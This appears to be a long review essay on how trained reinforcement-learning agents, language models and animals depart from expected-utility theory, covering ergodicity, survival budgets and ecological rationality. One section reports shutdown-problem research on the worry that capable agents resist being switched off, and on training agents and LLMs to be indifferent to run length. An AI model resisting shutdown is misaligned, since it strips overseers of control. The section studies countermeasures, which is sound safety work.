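We can work out what such an agent learns about a single choice. Suppose a fair draw gives payoff xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and the agent has learned what each marble pays, so that V equals the payoff. With many candidate draws, the environment selects xᵢ with probability

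qᵢ = pᵢe^(βxᵢ) / [p₁e^(βx₁) + … + pₙe^(βxₙ)].

The agent learns the average payoff in this environment, q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ, which is

Q = [p₁e^(βx₁)x₁ + … + pₙe^(βxₙ)xₙ] / [p₁e^(βx₁) + … + pₙe^(βxₙ)].

This is the weighted-utility formula, with utility u(x) = x and weight g(x) = e^(βx). Grau-Moya and colleagues give the same valuation without using that name, and show that for small β it is approximately the mean plus β times the variance. They call it very similar to the entropic risk measure, but the two can differ considerably. With β = −1, an urn with five green and five red marbles is worth −0.76 by the weighted formula and −0.43 by the entropic measure. This matters because the entropic measure is equivalent to expected utility with an exponential utility function, whereas the weighted formula can violate independence.

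For example, when β = −1, an agent might choose between a white marble and a draw from an urn of 87 green and 13 red marbles. The draw is worth −0.05, so the agent prefers the white marble. If a coin flip then decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a green marble, choosing the white marble is worth 0.27 and choosing the urn is worth 0.32, so the agent's preference reverses.

The formula can violate monotonicity. It assigns −0.961 to an urn with nine red marbles and one white, but −0.970 to one with nine red and one green, even though green has a higher reward than white. The green marble has a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for the white marble, so replacing white with green gives the red marbles a larger share of the total weight and lowers the average.

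The 66 test choices could not reveal either violation, because the alternative was always a sure 0. The formula implies that an agent with β = −1 accepts an urn only if it has more than 7.4 green marbles for each red one, as 12 of the 66 mixtures do. An expected-utility maximiser for whom losing 1 is 7.4 times as bad as winning 1 is good would make the same choices. To tell the two agents apart, a tester would have to offer choices between two mixed urns, or add a coin flip as above. The experiments show that this kind of training changes attitudes to risk, but whether the trained agents violate independence as the formula predicts remains untested.

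Among the features of complex environments, this one most resembles the presence of other agents, since the outcomes depend on what the agent expects. Extra randomness alone would not have the same effect, because an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to avoid it. The agents with β = −1 also chose well for their training environment, where the risky urn gave less reward, and they look cautious only because the test draws are fair.

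### Unfamiliar marbles

To study ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained 20 networks separately on urns with green, white and red marbles. The networks gave similar valuations to familiar urns, but because they had started from different random weights, their valuations differed for urns with marbles of a new colour. These differences grew as the number of unfamiliar marbles increased.

Another agent then learned to make the final choice using only the average and spread of the 20 networks' valuations for each urn. Its training included blue marbles, which the networks had not been trained on, so it could learn what usually happens when the networks disagree. A blue marble was worth −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version. The test replaced the blue marbles with yellow ones, which neither the networks nor this agent had been trained on.

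Experience with blue marbles determined how the agent treated yellow ones. As the number of yellow marbles increased, the agent chose the sure urn more often if blue marbles had been worth −1, and less often if they had been worth 1 or more. The pattern was the same when the agent had to learn the urns' contents by drawing from them.

The method also worked in a gridworld, a small simulated room divided into tiles, with 20 marbles at random positions. The agent could see only two tiles in each direction and had 80 steps to collect green marbles, worth 1, and avoid red ones, worth −1. The experimenters then added grey marbles, which were new to every part of the system, and averaged the test results over 200 starting layouts. An agent with good experience of blue marbles collected most of the grey ones and still avoided the red. An agent with bad experience of blue marbles collected fewer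 grey ones, and also slightly fewer green ones because the grey marbles it was avoiding blocked its way.

These agents respond to unfamiliarity, but an expected-utility maximiser could make the same choices. An agent with a single prior could infer from the blue marbles that unfamiliar marbles usually pay −1, and avoid yellow ones for that reason. In Ellsberg's test, the agent would choose between a known even chance of a prize and a bet that a yellow marble is good, then between the same even chance and a bet that the marble is bad. No single prior could explain a strict preference for the known chance both times.

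### Short memory and bad early luck

The argument for Bayes-optimal choice assumes that the agent can remember what it has seen. Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, analysed an agent that remembers only its most recent outcomes. The agent learns by a simple form of reinforcement learning, but the study is a mathematical model rather than an experiment with trained networks.

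In the simplest version, the agent has a fixed estimate for each option, equal to that option's true expected payoff. It remembers only its last choice and the payoff it received, which it adds to the estimate for that option. It then chooses by softmax and forgets the earlier payoff. The preferred option is the one it chooses more often in the long run.

We can apply this to the common-ratio gambles with a softmax temperature of 400. In the first choice, the agent's fixed estimates are 3,000 for the sure amount and 3,200 for the 80% chance of 4,000. After taking the sure 3,000, it values that option at 6,000, so it switches to the gamble only 0.1% of the time. After losing the gamble, it values both options at their fixed estimates again and switches 38% of the time. Since one gamble in five loses, it leaves the gamble after 7.6% of plays. In the long run, it therefore takes the sure amount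 99% of the time, although the gamble has the higher expected payoff.

In the second choice, the agent has a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. Both options usually yield nothing, so the agent often switches between them. It switches away from the 3,000 option after 40% of plays and from the 4,000 option after 38%, so it chooses the 4,000 option about 52% of the time. Its majority choice has reversed, as in the common-ratio effect. An agent with the same temperature and a very long memory would choose the 4,000 option more often than the 3,000 option in both choices, 73% of the time in the first and 56% in the second.

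Perepelitsa found reversals of this kind over a range of payoffs and odds. The agent is also risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses, as in prospect theory. It never ranks a lottery below one that is plainly worse, but its preferences form a cycle over some sets of three lotteries. Rank-dependent and weighted utility both require transitivity, so neither can fully describe the agent, even though it shows the common-ratio effect. The violations come from the agent's limited memory and disappear as the memory grows.

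Bad luck can mislead an agent with a perfect memory too. Suppose an agent starts by playing a risky option that pays 3 or 0 with equal chance. If its average payoff ever falls below 1, it switches permanently to a safe option that pays 1. The risky option averages 1.5, but the agent has a 62% chance of eventually abandoning it.

To see this, keep a running balance of the agent's winnings minus what the safe option would have paid. A win adds 2 to the balance, a loss subtracts 1, and the agent gives up when the balance reaches −1. Let q be the probability that this ever happens. Half the time the agent loses its first play and gives up at once. Otherwise its balance is 2, and it has to fall by one unit three times, each with probability q. Therefore

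q = ½ + ½q³,

and the solution below 1 is (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

The agent becomes biased against risky options because it tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. If early luck makes a risky option look too good, the agent keeps choosing it and learns its true value, but if early luck makes it look too bad, the agent stops choosing it and learns nothing more about it. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The agent would eventually correct its estimate if it occasionally tried the abandoned option at random.

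Like other sampling errors, this bias doesn't violate the axioms, because only the agent's estimate is wrong. But a tester who calculated expected utilities from the true odds would see the agent prefer a sure 1 to an even chance of 3 or nothing, and might fit a concave utility function or a probability weighting to it. There is more room for such mistakes in harder environments, because the agent has more to sample and learns less from each sample.

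### Random choice between trajectory lengths

Some researchers have deliberately trained agents to depart from expected utility. They are working on the shutdown problem, the worry that a capable agent might resist being switched off because it could achieve more by continuing. Their proposed solution is an agent that prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent's run ends. Its preferences would be incomplete, so no single utility function could represent them.

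Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to produce this pattern. The agent goes through the same small gridworld many times in a row, collecting coins. It can choose a longer run by pressing a button that delays shutdown. In the i-th run of the series, a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward.

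Suppose runs can have two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the most it can. Two runs of the same length earn 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, and two runs of different lengths earn 1 + 1.05 = 2.05. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember its earlier runs or tell which run it is in. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half, which earns 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of at least two runs, every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

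In their main gridworld, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value, for 131,072 runs each. They measured how randomly an agent chose between lengths by entropy, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses both equally often. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, roughly what an agent would score by pressing the button 97% of the time. The agents with the new reward averaged 0.995, close to an even split. The ordinary agents collected 94% of what was available for the length they had chosen, and the agents with the new reward collected 90%.

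Random choice could also come from indifference, which the small-improvement test would detect. If an indifferent agent were offered a better coin in the longer run, it should choose that run every time. Thornley and colleagues came close to this test by training separate agents with different pairs of coins. One coin was always worth 1, while the other ranged from 0.01 to 100, and the reward no longer corrected for the difference. The entropy of the agents' choices between run lengths stayed above 0.5 whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. At an entropy of 0.5, an agent chooses one length 89% of the time, so the coins' values still had a considerable influence. Each agent also saw only one pair of coins, whereas a stricter test would change the coins after training.

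The agents learned about as fast as ordinary ones, which Thornley and colleagues take as evidence that the "shutdownability tax" is small. But Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The size of the tax depends partly on how performance is measured. The 90% score counts only coins available at the chosen length. In total coin value, an agent that takes the coin worth 3 in half its runs and the coin worth 2 in the other half averages 2.5, about 17% less than the 3 it would get by always pressing the button.

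Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with the same reward on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They used two common learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, with five seeds for each. This is closer to the stricter test, because each agent faced many combinations of coins and lengths without further training:

| Agent | Entropy over lengths | Share of available coins collected |
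|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The agents with the new reward still chose randomly in new gridworlds, though less evenly than in the single gridworld of the earlier study. They also collected a larger share of the available coins there than the ordinary agents did, although the ordinary agents did better in the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly kept the agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

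None of these gridworlds involves chance, so the agents were choosing between certain outcomes. The proposal is mainly meant for choices between lotteries, where the agent should never give up reward to make a longer or shorter run more likely. Thornley and colleagues argue that agents trained to choose lengths at random would probably behave this way, because otherwise they would be like someone who flips a coin to decide when they could just choose, and then pays to bias the coin.

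A LessWrong forum post about a later version of the project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a test of this idea on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers first used the new reward to train the models on written choices that involved no chance. They then gave the models 500 choices between lotteries. One option left the odds of an early shutdown unchanged, while the other made a longer run more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score at every run length.

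Suppose the first option gives an even chance of a short run scoring 4 or a long run scoring 10, an average of 7. The second gives a 10% chance of a short run scoring 3 and a 90% chance of a long run scoring 9, an average of 8.4. An agent that maximises its expected score takes the second option, but an agent that doesn't care about length takes the first, because it scores higher than the second on both short and long runs.

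Training cut Qwen's average probability of choosing the second kind of option from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Both models moved in the intended direction, but fully meeting the aim would require a probability of 0. The untrained models weren't reliable maximisers of expected score either, since that would require a probability of 1.

Choosing the first option once is compatible with expected utility, because an agent might care mainly about the chance of scoring 10. A more informative control test let Qwen change the odds with no penalty and left the score at each length unchanged. Qwen was close to indifferent. If longer runs score more, as in the example, the change improves the lottery over scores, and every expected-utility maximiser that wants a higher score must take it. Qwen's indifference would then violate monotonicity, unless length itself counts as part of the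 outcome. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised the score at every length, so it seems to have learned a broader aversion than intended.

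## Agents trained where gains compound or resources run out

In most of the experiments so far, rewards added up, and a bad outcome didn't reduce what the agent could win later. Investments and populations instead grow by multiplication, and an agent that runs out of resources may have to stop. Compounding gains and the possibility of running out can each change which risks are worth taking. Some researchers argue that expected return, the standard objective of reinforcement learning, is the wrong objective in such environments.

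### Growth across many agents and growth over time

Suppose each round of a gamble multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance, and the agent stakes all of it each time. After one round, it has 1.05 times its original wealth on average. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the original. Their average is 1.10, but three of the four are losses.

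Expected growth is the growth of average wealth across many agents. Growth over time is what a single agent experiences over a long run of rounds. If the chance of loss is p, the two growth factors per round are

expected growth: 1.5(1−p) + 0.6p

growth over time: 1.5^(1−p) × 0.6^p.

With even odds, the arithmetic mean of wealth's growth factor per round is 1.05 and the geometric mean is about 0.95. After 100 rounds, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, while the median agent has about 0.5% of what it started with, and 14% of agents are ahead. About one agent in 62,000 wins at least 71 rounds, and these agents account for more than half of the average.

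A process is ergodic if the average across many agents equals the average over time for one agent, which is not true of wealth in this game. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) conclude that expected return is a poor objective for anyone who cares how an individual agent performs.

The two objectives lead to different choices, so a tester can tell them apart. Let the alternative be a safe option that leaves wealth unchanged. An agent that maximises expected wealth switches to safety when 1.5(1−p) + 0.6p falls below 1, at a chance of loss of about 0.56. An agent that maximises growth over time switches when 1.5^(1−p) × 0.6^p falls below 1, at

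p = ln 1.5 / (ln 1.5 − ln 0.6) ≈ 0.44.

Between 0.44 and 0.56, the first agent gambles and the second doesn't.

### Growth maximisation as logarithmic utility

If Rₜ is the factor by which round t multiplies wealth, then after T rounds

ln W_T = ln W₀ + ln R₁ + ln R₂ + … + ln R_T.

When the rounds are independent and offer the same gamble, the average of ln Rₜ approaches E[ln R] as T grows. The policy that grows wealth fastest over time therefore also maximises expected log wealth. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), an early paper in ergodicity economics, notes this equivalence.

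A growth maximiser therefore maximises expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, which makes it risk-averse in money. With a wealth of 1,000, for example, it takes the 3,000 option in both common-ratio choices, which is consistent with the independence axiom. It violates only the continuity axiom, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the agent refuses any gamble with even a tiny chance of losing everything.

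Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend the result beyond multiplicative gains. For a class of wealth processes, they show that maximising growth is the same as maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is linear when gains add and logarithmic when they multiply. They predict that an agent's apparent utility function will change when its environment does. For trained agents, compounding would then change attitudes to risk, but the agents would still satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

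Economists dispute whether everyone should want the fastest growth. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares growth maximisers with expected-utility maximisers on a standard investment problem. A growth maximiser puts a share (μ − r)/σ² of its wealth in a risky asset, where μ is the asset's expected return, σ its volatility and r the return on a safe asset. An expected-utility maximiser with constant relative risk aversion γ invests a share (μ − r)/(γσ²). If the risky asset returns 6% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, the growth maximiser puts all its wealth in the risky asset, while an expected-utility maximiser with γ = 2 puts in half. The two invest the same share only when γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility.

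The disagreement persists over long horizons. In the coin game, a risk-neutral agent prefers to gamble whether the game lasts one round or 1,000, because its expected wealth grows with each round. After 1,000 rounds it will almost certainly be poor, but that doesn't make its preferences inconsistent.

### Repeated gambles within an episode

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, tested whether trained agents maximise expected wealth or growth. In their simpler task, a safe action multiplied wealth by 1.2. A risky action multiplied it by 0.5 with probability p and by 2 otherwise. By the same method as above, an agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when p rises above 0.533, and one that maximises growth should switch when p rises above 0.368.

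The agents were Deep Q-Networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, and each saw only its current wealth. For each value of p and each number of rounds per episode, the experimenters trained 40 agents for 10,000 episodes. Agents that made one choice per episode switched almost exactly where an expected-value maximiser would. When the agents repeated the choice within an episode, carrying their wealth from round to round, the switching point moved towards the growth prediction.

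In the second task, the agent chose what fraction of its wealth to invest in an asset that tripled in value with probability p and otherwise lost 80% of its value. An expected-value maximiser invests everything once p exceeds 0.286. A growth maximiser follows the Kelly criterion, from John Kelly's 1956 paper, and invests a fraction 1.75p − 0.5 when that lies between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, the growth maximiser invests 37.5% of its wealth, while the expected-value maximiser invests all of it.

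For this task, Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 actor-critic agents per setting for 100,000 episodes, with a starting wealth of 10. In each agent, one network chose the fraction and another estimated the resulting reward. The agent chose a fraction once, and the environment applied it for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The reward was the total change in wealth. The agents' choices were close to the all-or-nothing strategy with one round and moved towards the Kelly fractions as the number of rounds increased.

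In another version, each agent trained on games whose win probability varied between episodes. These agents also approached the Kelly strategy as the number of rounds grew, but they needed more training episodes and longer games, and their learning was harder to stabilise.

### Why repetition changed the agents' choices

Verbruggen and colleagues emphasise that they didn't alter the reward. They argue that repetition exposes the agent to compounding, and that typical outcomes come to dominate its experience. This could mean either that repetition changes which policy is best, or that the best policy stays the same and the agent fails to learn it.

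Playing more rounds doesn't change which policy maximises expected wealth. The rounds are independent, so the expected value of the product of their multipliers is the product of the expected values. In the simpler task with a 45% chance of loss, the risky action multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average and the safe one by 1.2. Over 20 rounds, always choosing the risky action multiplies expected wealth by 278, compared with 38 for the safe action. An agent that maximised expected wealth would switch to the safe action at a loss probability of 0.533, however many rounds it played. The agents that switched earlier earned less expected reward than they could have, even though most people would prefer their results.

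In *Beyond expected value* (2025), Sheng and Baumann explicitly change the objective to combine expected return with growth over time. If the return is final wealth x, and expected log wealth measures growth, the agent still maximises expected utility, with a weighted sum of x and ln x as its utility function.

One reason the repeated agents might fail to learn the best policy is that they rarely see the largest gains. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Klein, 2012) studied averages over a finite number N of compounding processes. These averages follow the expected value at first, then fall away from it towards growth over time. The time before they depart by a given amount increases only with the logarithm of N, roughly. In the paper's simulations, doubling the number of processes delayed the departure by about 2.7 units of time. *The sum of log-normal variates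 in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) gives a rule of thumb: observing the expected value for a time t takes about eᵗ processes.

The rarity of large gains alone doesn't seem to explain the results of the investment task. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of winning each round and always invests everything. Over 20 rounds, 87% of its expected final wealth comes from episodes with at least 18 wins. These happen about once in 5,000 episodes, or about 20 times in 100,000 episodes of training, so sampling could well distort what the agent learns. Over ten rounds, however, 87% comes from episodes with at least nine wins, which happen about once in 93 episodes, or more than 1,000 times during training. Verbruggen and colleagues report close agreement with the Kelly strategy even with relatively few repetitions.

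Another experiment suggests that playing a gamble repeatedly doesn't reliably teach an agent to maximise growth. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train an agent on the game with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.6. The agent started with 100 and chose what fraction to stake in each round. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran its policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,010 because the larger sample included some of the rare winning runs.

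Baumann and colleagues attribute the agent's risky policy to a few very high returns in training, which led it to value large stakes highly. The other team also appeals to rare gains, but uses their absence to explain caution. Whether an agent becomes cautious or risk-taking may depend on the learning algorithm. When Baumann and colleagues instead rewarded changes in log wealth, for which the best stake is 25%, the median over 100 runs was 5,645 and the mean was 15,883.

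The loss function, which measures the errors that training tries to reduce, could also explain the caution. Verbruggen and colleagues trained their Deep Q-Networks with a common loss function called Smooth L1. In its usual form, it squares errors smaller than 1 and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. Minimising squared errors gives an estimate of the average, while minimising absolute errors gives an estimate of the median. The network therefore learns the average when outcomes are close together and something near the median when they are far apart.

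When the chance of loss is 51%, a simplified agent that estimates only its wealth after the next round gambles with a wealth of 1 but plays safe with a wealth of 10. With a wealth of 1, the gamble leads to 0.5 or 2, and the agent learns the average, 1.235, which is more than the safe 1.2. With a wealth of 10, the gamble leads to 5 or 20. The average, 12.35, is still more than the safe 12, but the estimate that minimises Smooth L1 is 5.96. Wealth can build up only over repeated rounds, so repetition could make the agents cautious in this way even with unlimited data.

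This loss function can also produce real violations of independence. An agent that has learned its estimates perfectly values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 3,999.75, so it prefers that gamble to a sure 3,000. But it values a 25% chance of 3,000 at 0.33 and a 20% chance of 4,000 at 0.25, so it prefers the chance of 3,000. This pattern is the reverse of the common-ratio effect. The environment is as simple as possible, and the agent violates the axiom only because the rewards are large relative to the scale of the loss function. Compounding would make such violations more likely by making rewards larger.

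Retraining the agents could separate these explanations. If the switching point returned to 0.533 with many more episodes, limited sampling was the cause. If it returned when squared error replaced Smooth L1, the cause was the loss function. The optimiser may also matter, because both experiments used Adam, which scales each update by the size of recent gradients and so limits how much a single extreme episode can change the network.

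### Survival and the number of rounds left

An agent can also fail permanently even when its gains don't compound. In an example from the 2026 paper by Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip has a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed.

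As with the earlier agent that could run out of energy, maximising the expected total already takes this into account. If the robot's later deliveries are worth V, the direct route is worth 0.99(90 + V) and the safe route is worth 80 + V, so the safe route is better when V is above 910. For a fixed number of trips, the best policy is therefore to take the safe route until 11 trips remain, then the direct route.

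### Losses capped by a budget

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can run out of resources. Each agent adds its rewards to a budget b. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more. It can't lose more than it has, so a reward of R changes its budget by the larger of R and −b. The results are theorems and calculated optimal policies, so they describe what successful training should produce.

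In their main example, an AI assistant answers a person whose accumulated satisfaction is the budget. The person ends the conversation when it runs out. A satisfied response is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has three options, and its budget is 10:

| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with losses capped at 10 |
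|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The cap turns both −20 and −100 into −10. The moderate answer is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and the extreme answer 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The assistant therefore gives the extreme answer in the last round, even though the moderate one has the highest expected reward without the cap.

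This choice maximises the expected value of a utility function that equals the reward down to −10 and stays flat below that. The assistant satisfies the independence axiom. Its choice looks risk-seeking to a tester who counts the full loss of 100, but that tester has mistaken the assistant's decision problem by using uncapped rewards as outcomes.

Larger penalties don't help, because changing −100 to −1,000 leaves the capped value at −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can instead reward an action whose outcomes don't overlap with those of the harmful one. Here, the designer would have to raise the reward for a neutral response from 1 to more than 9 to make the assistant ask for more detail. Raising the reward for satisfied responses would only make the extreme answer more attractive, because that answer satisfies the person more often.

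### When survival pressure produces caution or risk-seeking

With more rounds to come, an action's value is its expected capped reward plus the expected value of continuing if the agent survives. The cap encourages risk, and the possibility of losing future rewards discourages it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove three results about the balance between them:

- With a large enough budget, the agent is risk-neutral. This is guaranteed when the budget exceeds the largest possible loss in one round multiplied by the number of rounds left.
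- With a small budget and a valuable enough future, the agent takes the action most likely to keep it going. It does so when the increase in its chance of survival outweighs the reward it gives up, so caution is more likely over long horizons.
- With a small budget and little time left, the agent chooses by good outcomes alone and ignores how bad the others are.

Caution may be the better choice only over a long horizon. With a budget of 10, the assistant needs ten rounds of asking for detail to reach 20, but one successful extreme answer gets it there at once, saving nine rounds. If each saved round is worth about 7, a 5% risk of losing the rest of the conversation is too high only when the rest is worth more than about 1,200, or some 170 rounds. This rough estimate fits the calculated policies, in which the assistant stops choosing the risky action somewhere between horizons of 100 and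 200 rounds.

A smaller example shows the same reversal. An agent with a budget of 1 chooses each round between a sure gain of 1 and a coin flip that wins or loses 10. With three rounds left, starting with the flip gives an expected final budget of 6.875, compared with 6.5 for starting with the sure gain. With ten rounds left, starting with the flip gives 10 and starting with the sure gain gives 11.

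Jarne Ornia and colleagues informally tested five language models on this game. Three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, correctly chose the flip with three rounds left and the sure gain with ten. When the prompt told them to answer quickly, all three chose the sure gain in the three-round game. Two models without extended reasoning chose the sure gain in both games. Gemini made the right choice in the ten-round game, but its working counted the full loss of 10 instead of capping it at the budget.

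## Decision rules adapted to changing environments

Animals evolved in places where food and danger change over time, and some biologists think this explains why they choose inconsistently in laboratories. This explanation is the most developed version of the hypothesis that complex environments produce departures from expected-utility maximisation. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that natural selection produces "ecologically rational" rules, which work well in the situations an animal normally meets. The same rules can lead to choices that look irrational in an experiment that lacks the structure of the natural environment.

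One important part of that structure is autocorrelation, the tendency of conditions to resemble those in the recent past or nearby. Suppose an animal must survive 30 days to breed, and predators are common or rare with equal chance. A cautious habit gives a daily survival chance of 98% when predators are rare and 80% when they are common. A bold habit gives 99% and 75%. If predator numbers change independently each day, caution is better, because average daily survival is 89% instead of 87%. If they stay the same all month, boldness is better, because almost no animal survives a month of common predators with either habit, and in a month of rare ones the bold habit gives a 74% chance of survival, compared with 55%. In that case the animal should behave as if predators were rare, which an observer could mistake for a distorted belief about the odds.

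### Options that may disappear

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that autocorrelation can also produce intransitive choices. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) found the same for an animal that maximises its rate of food gain. A small example with similar features shows how.

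A forager has two hours before dark and wants as much food as possible on average. Food A is worth 19 units, but takes both hours to eat and gives nothing if left unfinished. Food B gives 10 units an hour and always lasts until dark. Food C gives 12 units an hour, but has a 50% chance of disappearing after the first hour. Any food that is missing at the start stays missing.

| Foods present | Expected total from each first choice | Best first choice |
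|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 19; B: 10 + 10 = 20 | B |
| B and C | B: 10 + ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 21; C: 12 + ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 23 | C |
| A and C | A: 19; C: 12 + ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 18 | A |

The forager prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. C is worth more when B is there to fall back on. The forager also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom. It takes A when only A and C are present, but starts with C when B is added.

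In the model by Houston and colleagues, a dangerous but plentiful food serves as insurance against a run of bad luck. Fawcett and colleagues explain that a well-fed animal can avoid this food while relying on it for emergencies. Without it, the animal may have to take more risks earlier to keep its reserves up.

McNamara and colleagues also allow better options to reappear. If C were missing but had a 30% chance of returning for the second hour, starting with B would be worth 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 20.6. The forager would then choose B over A if A were worth 20.5, but it would choose A if C were gone for good.

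In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis objected that these results are not anomalous because there are really more than three options. This seems right. In the example, starting with C gives 24 or 22 units when B is present but 24 or 12 when it isn't, so C is a different lottery in each case. If the outcome is the total food eaten by dark, the forager is a risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser. A reinforcement-learning agent trained successfully in this environment would choose the same way under the standard objective.

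The inconsistency reduces the forager's food intake if it applies its rule where the current options no longer predict future ones. Suppose an experimenter lets it finish one food and then removes everything. A is now worth 19 units, C 12 and B 10, so a forager that still picks B over A gets 10 units instead of 19. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty told Nature News that animals may have evolved to decide whether to eat an item or keep looking, so that choosing between simultaneous options is unusual for them.

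As with the short-memory agent, the forager's cycle rules out rank-dependent and weighted utility. A better model would include what the agent expects to be available next.

### Food found when hungry

Animals also tend to prefer food that they learned about when they were hungry. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, a review of work with starlings, describes the usual experiment. Experimenters introduce an animal to two food sources one at a time, and make sure that it is hungrier, or has worked harder, when it meets one of them. Later the animal chooses between the two. Such experiments gave consistent results in starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers.

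*Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which starlings preferred a signal that had required 16 one-metre flights to one that had required four, although the food reward was the same. Hunger at the time of the choice doesn't explain the effect. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports another experiment in which animals preferred the option they had learned about while deprived of food, whether or not they were hungry during the test.

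A simple learning rule could produce this preference. Suppose an animal remembers each food by how much it improved the logarithm of its reserves. A food that provided 5 units when reserves were 2 would have a remembered value of ln(7/2) ≈ 1.25. A food that provided 6 units when reserves were 10 would have a remembered value of only ln(16/10) ≈ 0.47, so the animal would choose the smaller meal, which violates monotonicity. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would consider what each meal adds to its present reserves and choose the larger one. Fawcett and colleagues cite an experiment in which animals did prefer the less profitable source.

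They also review evolutionary simulations in which such a bias is beneficial only when conditions alternate slowly between rich and poor, the best option differs between the two, and the animal cannot observe the conditions directly. Suppose food X yields 11 units in rich periods and 2 in poor ones, while food Y yields 8 and 4. X has the higher plain average, 6.5 to 6. If hunger doubles the weight of what the animal learns in poor periods, Y has the higher weighted average, 5.3 to 5. Y provides 3 fewer units when food is plentiful, but its 2 extra units in a poor period may keep the animal alive.

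Hunger can be a good guide to the food supply. *Trust your gut* compared simulated foragers that tracked the food supply using Bayes' theorem with others that responded only to their own energy reserves. The second group did almost as well, without having to remember what they had found.

How an animal learns about an option can affect its later choices. Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, found that cuttlefish normally prefer two shrimps to one. After six rounds in which choosing one shrimp over none earned a small reward, they chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Cuttlefish that had eaten six small shrimps without making any choices still preferred two, so fullness alone doesn't explain the change.

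Differences in hunger can also make consistent animals look inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) argues that experimenters sometimes unintentionally leave animals in different energy states. If the animals offered one set of options are hungrier than those offered another, a difference in their preferences doesn't violate any axiom. Testers should therefore equalise the animals' energy reserves, just as they should reset a trained agent's wealth before each gamble.

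### Worse odds with earlier information

Starlings sometimes choose a lower chance of the same reward. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave them a choice between two uncertain, delayed rewards. With one option, the birds learned in advance whether food was coming, but couldn't use this information to change the outcome. When the information came immediately after the choice, they strongly preferred this option even though it was less likely to bring food. They didn't strongly prefer it when the information came just before the outcome.

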